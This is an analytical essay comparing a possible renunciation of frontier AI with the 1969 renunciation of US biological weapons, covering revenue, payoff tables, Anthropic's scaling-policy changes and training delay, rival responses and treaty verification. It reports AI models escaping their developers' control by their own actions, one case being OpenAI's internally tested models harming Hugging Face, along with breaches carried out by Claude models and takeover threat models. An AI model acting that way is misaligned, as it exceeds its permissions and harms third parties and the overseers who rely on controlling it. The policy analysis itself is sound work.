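Frontier AI brings in a great deal of money. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reported that its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion in October. The two companies have counted revenue differently, so the totals are not strictly comparable.

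The American biological programme brought in no revenue and cost $36.4 million a year, roughly $320 million in today's money, whereas Anthropic now takes in that much in less than two days.

Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. That loss does not make it easier to stop building new models, because the company has committed to spending about $900 billion, almost all of it on computing, and about half of that falls due by the end of 2030. If it stopped, it would still have to honour those contracts or negotiate its way out of them.

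Most of the revenue comes from models that already exist, so a company that stopped training new ones would lose revenue gradually, as customers moved to better models elsewhere. OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, and The Straits Times attributes its recovery partly to new models and lower prices. If every developer stopped together, none would lose customers this way. The commercial cost of giving up frontier AI therefore depends far more on what rivals do than the cost of giving up anthrax did.

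Frontier AI systems also serve many purposes. Javorsky points out that biotechnology flourished after governments banned biological weapons, and she expects careful regulation to help AI too. But drug companies never needed biological weapons to make vaccines, whereas with frontier AI the product and the hazard may be the same system. Claude models carried out the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July, and Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September.

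### Whether anything else would deter a rival

In 1969 the United States could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Nixon reportedly told an aide that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. That threat would presumably still deter a rival from using AI to cripple the American power grid, but it would do little against the routine theft and spying that make up most cyberattacks, because these are small and hard to trace. Symington had raised the same weakness in nuclear deterrence when he asked Meselson about anonymous biological attacks.

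AI can also protect its owner in a way that biological weapons could not. A system that finds flaws in software lets its owner repair them before an attacker can exploit them, whereas a stock of anthrax does not make anyone immune to anthrax. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, relies on this difference when it claims that "no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools". According to the article, Chinese hackers have already attacked Taiwanese government websites with the help of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

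The article is right that a country under attack needs good defensive tools, but how good they have to be depends on the attacker's system. The defender needs a system that can find whatever the attacker's can. Today's models might be enough if nobody built anything more capable, but they would gradually become inadequate if a rival kept building better ones.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and they think the fear of sabotage could discourage the attempt. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that could wreck a rival's most dangerous AI project might not need an equally advanced one, much as a country with nuclear missiles did not need anthrax.

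Sabotage is a less dependable substitute for frontier AI than nuclear weapons were for biological ones. A president could order a nuclear reply after an attack, but would have to order sabotage before the rival finished its system, and so would need to know how far the rival had got. In 1969 American officials could rely on their missiles even though they knew almost nothing about the Soviet biological programme. A country that had renounced frontier AI might also find it harder to hack into a well-defended data centre, and bombing one could start a war. Even if the threat of sabotage deterred a bid for dominance, the rival could still use AI for everyday spying and theft.

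### The two-by-two comparison with a valuable capability

The earlier comparison of American and Soviet choices gives a different answer when the capability is valuable. The numbers here are illustrative. In the biological version, an American arsenal gave the United States 1 point, or 2 if the rival also had one. But keeping it subtracted 4 points by encouraging other states to acquire such weapons, and a rival's arsenal subtracted 6.

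Suppose frontier AI is worth *v* points to the United States if its rival has none and 2*v* if the rival has it, because defence then matters more. The other numbers stay the same. If the rival renounces, building is better than renouncing when *v* is more than 4. If the rival builds, building is better when 2*v* is more than 4, so *v* only has to exceed 2.

Renouncing is therefore better in both columns only while *v* is below 2. Between 2 and 4, the United States does better by making the same choice as its rival. Above 4, it does better by building whatever the rival does. With *v* at 5, the scores are:

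| | Rival renounces | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States renounces** | 0 | −6 |
| **United States builds** | +1 | 0 |

The 4-point penalty for encouraging others may be too low for AI. Doubling it to 8 would double both thresholds, so the United States should build regardless only if *v* exceeded 8. But frontier AI earns tens of billions of dollars a year and helps to defend a country's computers, so it is unlikely to be worth as little as biological weapons, which the Joint Chiefs gave up in one meeting. On usefulness alone, the case for giving up biological weapons therefore does not apply to frontier AI.

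### Adding the chance of losing control

Now suppose that the builder may lose control of its own system, with probability *q*, and that this would cost the United States 100 points. Building becomes worse by 100*q* in both columns. With *v* still at 5, renouncing is better if the rival renounces once *q* exceeds 1 per cent. It is better even if the rival builds once *q* exceeds 6 per cent. At 10 per cent, the scores are:

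| | Rival renounces | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States renounces** | 0 | −6 |
| **United States builds** | −9 | −10 |

As with biological weapons in 1969, the United States should renounce frontier AI regardless of what its rival does. The reason now is different, which is that frontier AI is valuable but too dangerous to own.

The size of the loss matters as much as the chance of it. If losing control meant a repairable breach and a loss of 5 points, the United States should build whenever its rival did, even if a breach were certain. If losing control meant human extinction and a loss of 10,000 points, a 0.06 per cent chance would be enough to justify renouncing whether or not its rival built. The July attack shows that small losses of control are fairly likely, but it cannot establish that very large ones are likely enough to justify renouncing frontier AI. People who favour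 renunciation have to argue for that separately.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are judgements about something that has never happened, and they cover all developers combined. If five equally risky projects produced a total risk of 10 per cent, each would carry about 2 per cent. If the loss is set at 100 points, a country running one of these projects should then make the same choice as its rival.

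A rival may also lose control of its system, which Hendrycks and colleagues warn would endanger every other country, and renouncing gives no protection against this. Let *r* be the chance that the rival's system escapes and does the same damage to the United States. If both countries build and the risks are independent, the American system adds only *q*(1 − *r*) to the chance of disaster, because the rival might have caused one anyway. If *r* is 50 per cent, *q* has to exceed 12 per cent, not 6, before renouncing is better. The danger from the rival cancelled out in the biological comparison, but here a rival that is more likely to lose control weakens the case for restraint.

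Some developers go further and argue that a careful builder makes the world safer by staying ahead of careless ones. Suppose that American work carried a 10 per cent risk but cut the rival's risk from 30 to 15 per cent, perhaps by producing safety methods that the rival adopted. The total risk would fall from 30 to 23.5 per cent, and building would again be the better choice. Nobody in the minutes of 1969 claimed that American biological weapons would make Soviet ones safer. The argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to build, and it depends on a guess about how the rival would respond.

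A company would weigh these numbers differently from a country. In 1969 the government that owned the weapons was also responsible for the people they might harm. An AI company receives the revenue, but people outside it would bear most of the damage from any disaster short of extinction. OpenAI's agents, for example, harmed Hugging Face as well as OpenAI. A company could therefore reasonably conclude that building AI was worth the risk to itself even when it was not worth the risk to the country.

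### Giving up only part of it

Nixon gave up only the part of "CBW" that the generals valued least, and a country might do the same with AI.

Using AI to design biological weapons is the closest match to what the United States renounced in 1969. This would earn little money, and the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids developing the weapons by any method. But AI could weaken one of the reasons for renouncing them. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argues that the United States left biological weapons out of its war plans because they did not keep well and might harm its own troops. AI tools that made an agent more predictable, or confined it to a particular area or population, could make the weapons more attractive to governments.

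An article from CEPA, a research institute in Washington, suggests that governments could promise not to use AI in research to develop advanced biological weapons. A joint promise would need the support of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents, which the article calls unlikely for now. But one country could make the promise alone, and a nuclear power would lose little by doing so. A more predictable agent would address Meselson's complaint about reliability, but it would give a nuclear power little that it lacked. It would matter more to states without nuclear weapons, which already had the most to gain from biological weapons in 1969.

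A country would find it harder to give up AI for hacking. In October 1969 officials had drawn the line between defensive and offensive biological research at manufacture. The obvious equivalent for AI is release, so a developer could test a model's ability to hack but promise never to sell one that hacks well. That promise would not have prevented the July attack, which came from models OpenAI was testing internally. A small sample of anthrax stays in its flask if the staff are careful, but these models got out by their own actions.

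Scher and colleagues would limit the size of training runs, the computations that produce AI models. Their draft treaty would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². People could keep using existing models. The treaty is meant for a coalition led by the United States and China, but one country could adopt the same limit alone. The limit is attractive because large runs need thousands of expensive chips, which are easier to count than laboratory flasks.

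The option of keeping only synthetic toxins, which Nixon rejected in 1970, would have classified weapons by their production method rather than their effects. A limit on computation has the same flaw, and it might fail because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. If, for example, better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, a developer could build an equally capable model within the limit after about fifteen months. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better methods and allow the limit to change. Nixon closed the toxin gap by giving up all toxins. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on dangerous abilities, but developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

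Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a cruder limit, a bill that would, according to the Free Beacon, outlaw building more AI computing capacity in the United States. Inspectors could easily detect violations. But a data centre may serve hospitals, banks and weapons designers at the same time, whereas the plant at Pine Bluff made little except biological agents for the Army. The bill would therefore stop much work that nobody considers dangerous, and it would still let developers train new models on the chips they already have.

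Others would ban only superintelligence. An article in the online magazine Persuasion argues that such systems would be fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions, so we could no longer assume that people control the most dangerous weapons. Superintelligence is the part of frontier AI most like biological weapons as Meselson described them, because a system nobody can control is of little use to its owner. It also earns no money yet, so a government could give it up without reducing anyone's current income.

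Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty of this kind, objects that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." The toxin decision is a counterexample, since Nixon renounced toxins made by chemical synthesis when the Defense Department admitted it could not yet make any. The Convention also covers microbes that nobody had discovered in 1972. Giving up a weapon before it exists may even be easier, because there are no stocks to destroy and no factory workers who need new jobs.

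But the officials of 1970 knew what a synthetic toxin would be and which work would lead to it. AI developers cannot say which training run would produce a superintelligence, and the work that might lead to one also produces their next commercial model. A government that wanted to be sure to avoid superintelligence would have to stop some runs that would have been harmless and profitable.

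## How rivals might respond if one country or company held back on frontier AI

A country or company that gave up profitable training runs would worry that rivals might use the time to overtake it. Nixon hardly had to worry about this with biological weapons, because his generals expected little from them. With frontier AI, the rivals' response could decide whether holding back makes anyone safer. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause because competitors might not pause too, but in November it delayed its next model without waiting for them to do the same.

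### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

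Anthropic replaced its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

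Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument against pausing alone. It says that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful one paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

The point about pace is sound when several developers are close together. The point about research is weaker, because a company that stops training new models can still study the ones it has. In a later essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong (quoted in Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). A pause would probably weaken a company's safety research slowly, as revenue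 fell and researchers left to work on newer models elsewhere.

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
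- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises would make Anthropic delay in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that led it to drop the old pledge. Even the promise to match careful competitors would rarely apply, because it requires evidence about all of them. If Anthropic had five competitors and an 80 per cent chance of getting good enough evidence about each, its chance of getting enough about all five would be 33 per cent. The July update of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments about competitors.

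### How much time one side can buy

According to Amodei, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, and American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the leading American company stopped alone, the world's most advanced AI would therefore stand still for a few months at most, and it might not slow at all if the company that stopped was in second place.

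A country could buy more time than a company could. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the American lead at around seven months. Even if the United States and China stopped together, Scher and colleagues think the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years unless the two enforced the limits worldwide.

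Amodei has written that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By his figures, the United States could not slow down that much alone without losing its lead.

All these estimates assume that Chinese developers would keep their present speed after the Americans stopped. They might slow down if much of their progress comes from copying American models. If they moved at half speed without new ones to learn from, they would take fourteen months to close a seven-month gap. They might speed up if customers, investors and researchers left American companies for Chinese ones.

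People also disagree about how much the lead is worth. Amodei thinks stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, but think the treaty is worth it. If they are right that superintelligence could kill everyone no matter who builds it, a six-month delay is worthwhile even if China builds the next model. But the same delay could be disastrous if the greater danger is what the Chinese government would do with an AI it controlled.

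### What competitors have copied so far

Anthropic has some evidence that others follow a leader's example. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its first one within a few months. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks one company's responsible practices spread to its rivals. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a believable account of rivalry between firms that hire from the same pool, but competition for recruits gives a foreign government little reason to follow.

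The companies also copied something fairly easy, since writing a safety policy is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed one of its danger thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

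On 12 September 2026 Amodei tried a more direct appeal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed three steps:

- Each company should give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
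- Democratic governments should seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that day that his company would do the same, according to Financial Express's *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan and that Musk had not named any policy.

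Altman's reply is the clearest case in 2026 of one company matching another's unilateral step. But evaluators alone do not slow a company down, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want them after losing control of its models in July.

On 30 November Anthropic went further, moving the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company planned to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and said it had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay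 for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety work had not gone well enough by January.

By Amodei's figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. It could be half of one American company's lead over another. Anthropic therefore accepted some competitive risk alone, nine months after saying it could not promise to do so.

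| | Promised whatever others did | Depended on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, February** | Publish safety plans and regular reports on risk | Delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all close competitors are careful |
| **Anthropic, September** | Permanent access for outside evaluators | Shared limits on the pace of progress, first among democracies and then with China |
| **OpenAI, September** | The same kind of access | No other step in Altman's reply |
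| **Anthropic, November** | Delay training by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before new models do AI research | A law that would control the pace for every developer |

### What the two governments have agreed to

In February Anthropic complained that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had little federal support. By the autumn the government was doing more. Anthropic and several other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. According to Amodei, it recommended measures similar to his embedded evaluators. In September the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

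Self-policing and a hotline could both make accidents less dangerous, but neither requires anyone to train models more slowly. Amodei's November proposal would require that. He wants a law that requires testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and lets regulators block a company from training a model or using it internally. The law would also limit how far AI systems could speed up the building of their successors. An American law would bind Anthropic's domestic competitors but not its Chinese ones.

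Amodei's terms for China are also hard to combine with an appeal for trust. He wants Beijing to cooperate on safety, but he wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and he says no slowdown should let China overtake. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to stop the race while it was ahead.

### Whether a rival would believe it

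Some officials in Washington had the same suspicion about Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests in 1985. If a government wants a rival to respond, Bidgood and Revill advise it to act when both sides are at a similar stage of building up their weapons, and to take steps that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse.

How a government announces a step may matter too. Gorbachev announced his halt through the Soviet news agency almost as soon as he had told Reagan privately. In 1991 President Bush sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before announcing US nuclear cuts on television. Bidgood and Revill recommend such private discussion so that the other side does not dismiss the offer as propaganda. They admit that good relations and the size of the cuts may have contributed as much to Bush's success as the private discussion did.

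The destruction of the American biological arsenal met most of these standards, but not advance discussion. The press covered it widely, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that Soviet diplomats and spies must have followed the reports. Even so, the destruction did not end Soviet suspicion. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, later said the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them.

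By these standards, a unilateral American pause on AI would have a poor chance of persuading China, because the technology is advancing quickly and the two countries are not at the same stage. A pause by one company would be harder still to interpret. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind, which built a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. Analysts who think this way would not find Anthropic's delay very reassuring while OpenAI and Google continued.

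Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that promised not to build such AI would also have to convince other countries that it would keep its word, though this is not Patell and Guest's subject. They draw on a distinction between losses that a government bears whatever it does later and losses that it bears only if it breaks its promise.

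Suppose keeping a promise is worth *H* to a government and breaking it is worth *B*. If the government has already spent *s* to show good faith, it compares *H* − *s* with *B* − *s*. The *s* cancels out, so the money it spent gives it no reason to keep the promise. A dishonest government would gladly pay *s* if its rivals then relaxed. Now suppose the government hands over a deposit *D* that it loses only if it breaks the promise. It compares *H* with *B* − *D*, and keeps the promise if *D* is greater than *B* − *H*.

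Anthropic cannot recover the six weeks it lost, but the loss is the same whether or not it runs a faster programme in January, so it does not prevent one. The cost to the company's owners is unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. A one-day rise proves little, and Amodei described earlier delays as costly, but a rival looking for proof of sacrifice would notice that investors did not seem to mind.

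Anthropic put its reputation at stake with its 2023 pledge, then withdrew the pledge and continued to grow. Nolan described mounting complaints from critics in the AI safety community, but these were not enough to prevent the withdrawal. Anthropic changed the policy openly and explained why, which makes its statements more trustworthy. But the change also shows that a company can revise its own promises when they become inconvenient.

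A government's promise could fail in the same way. Patell and Guest warn that leaders and their aims change, and that a deposit that looks huge today might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. If the gain from breaking the promise grew tenfold, the deposit would have to grow with it.

### What could replace the destruction of a stockpile

Nixon's promise was more than a statement of intent because rebuilding the arsenal would have taken two or three years.

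Deleting an AI model would not achieve the same thing. A model is a file of numbers, so a company could destroy one copy in front of witnesses and keep another. Even if it deleted every copy, its engineers would still know how to train a replacement. A pause in training is even easier to reverse, because the company can restart the run. It could also keep buying chips during the pause and resume with more computing power than before.

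Giving up hardware would be harder to reverse than giving up software. Anyone with a single copy of a program can make more, as with a microbe, but chips have to be manufactured. A country that dismantled its largest data centres would need time to replace them, though perhaps not much. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that developers have completed one frontier data centre in about four months, and that the fastest plan for a site using a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, takes twelve. Destroying the chips as well would lengthen the delay, because only a few companies can make them, but it would also destroy equipment that hospitals and banks use.

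Patell and Guest suggest a less wasteful arrangement, in which the United States would put many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The chips would work like the deposit *D*, but the United States could keep using them as long as it kept its promise.

The arrangement would also be fragile. A country with very powerful AI might take its chips back by force, but it would have to do so before the host could destroy them. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like this today.

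A country that destroys its capacity to build frontier AI makes its promise to hold back more believable, but is less able to respond if a rival cheats. The Joint Chiefs raised this concern in 1969 about giving up the biological weapons plant at Pine Bluff, and the other agencies accepted the risk because the United States would still have nuclear weapons. A country without an equally good substitute for frontier AI would want to keep its data centres ready, which would make its promise harder to trust.

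### Finding a hidden training run

Biological weapons are easy to hide, as the Soviet and Iraqi programmes showed. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity and come from a few manufacturers. An intelligence agency would therefore have a much better chance of finding a large AI project than the CIA had of finding Biopreparat.

Scher and colleagues would use this advantage to give their treaty the inspections that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Governments would trace chips from the factory, require owners to report them, monitor electricity use, listen to whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored building. H100s are powerful Nvidia chips, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

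A rough calculation shows why the number is so low. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the treaty's approval threshold of 10²² operations, and about four years to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which it bans training. But 100 hidden groups of 16 could reach the higher limit in two weeks, if engineers could make them work together efficiently over long distances. The 1,600 chips would cost about $50 million, which many governments could afford.

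Inspectors who find a data centre must also establish what it is being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. From outside, they would see the buildings but not the work, like the Western analysts who studied the military compound in Sverdlovsk. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, then relying on tamper-resistant devices built into the hardware so that inspectors can visit less often. Patell and Guest report an estimate that one flexible version of this technology might still need several years of development.

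Inspectors would also have to establish that no secret data centres or undisclosed models existed, which is much harder than showing that a particular site complies with the rules. To protect its methods, a company or government might also refuse access, as the United States did for its drug companies and biodefence laboratories in 2001.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help with a smaller part of the problem. Their access is permanent, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), so they could notice if the company resumed training early or ignored its own rules. They could not tell Beijing what other American companies or the government were doing, and Beijing might not trust evaluators who worked inside an American company.

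A leading country can hold back safely even if its detection is imperfect. If the United States is seven months ahead and can restart immediately, it keeps its lead as long as it discovers Chinese cheating within seven months. If restarting takes four months, it has only three months to discover the cheating. China would have no margin because it is already behind. This is a good reason for the leading country to go first, and for both to invest in monitoring before either stops.

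Discovery of a violation would also need to have consequences. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that governments will have no technical way to shut down one another's AI projects. In that case, fear of damaging their reputation would be the main thing keeping them in an agreement, and a country close to a decisive advantage might decide that the advantage was worth more than its reputation.

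### Copies that nobody can recall

In 1969 Meselson feared that small states would copy whatever the great powers worked out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make copying much easier. Developers cannot withdraw these models after release, just as the Army could not withdraw its field manual. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a copy can also cheaply undo much of the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

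American restraint could not withdraw open models that are already public. DeepSeek released R1, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Both exceed the proposed treaty's limit, and people would still have copies even if every government signed it. At best, restraint could delay the release of more capable open models.

The more rivals' developers learn from the leaders, the longer a leader's restraint could delay them. They can study published research, hire experienced staff or use distillation, which is training one model on the answers of another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants stronger measures against unauthorised distillation of American models, so he presumably thinks it helps his competitors, though he also has a commercial reason to object to it.

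If copying matters a great deal, a leading company could slow the spread of AI by not releasing its best models. The developers of open models would have no new answers to learn from, even if the company kept training in private. But a rival government would see that the company had stopped publishing its work and might be secretly building something far more powerful. The United States could reassure that government by stopping training as well, but it would lose the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

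If Chinese and open-weight developers gain little from copying the leader's models, they would soon pass a leader that stopped, and its example would have to influence them in some other way. Anthropic's pause on releases could provide a little evidence of how much copying matters, since these developers' progress might slow if they had been relying on Anthropic's models. But six weeks is probably too short to show a slowdown, and they can still learn from OpenAI's models.
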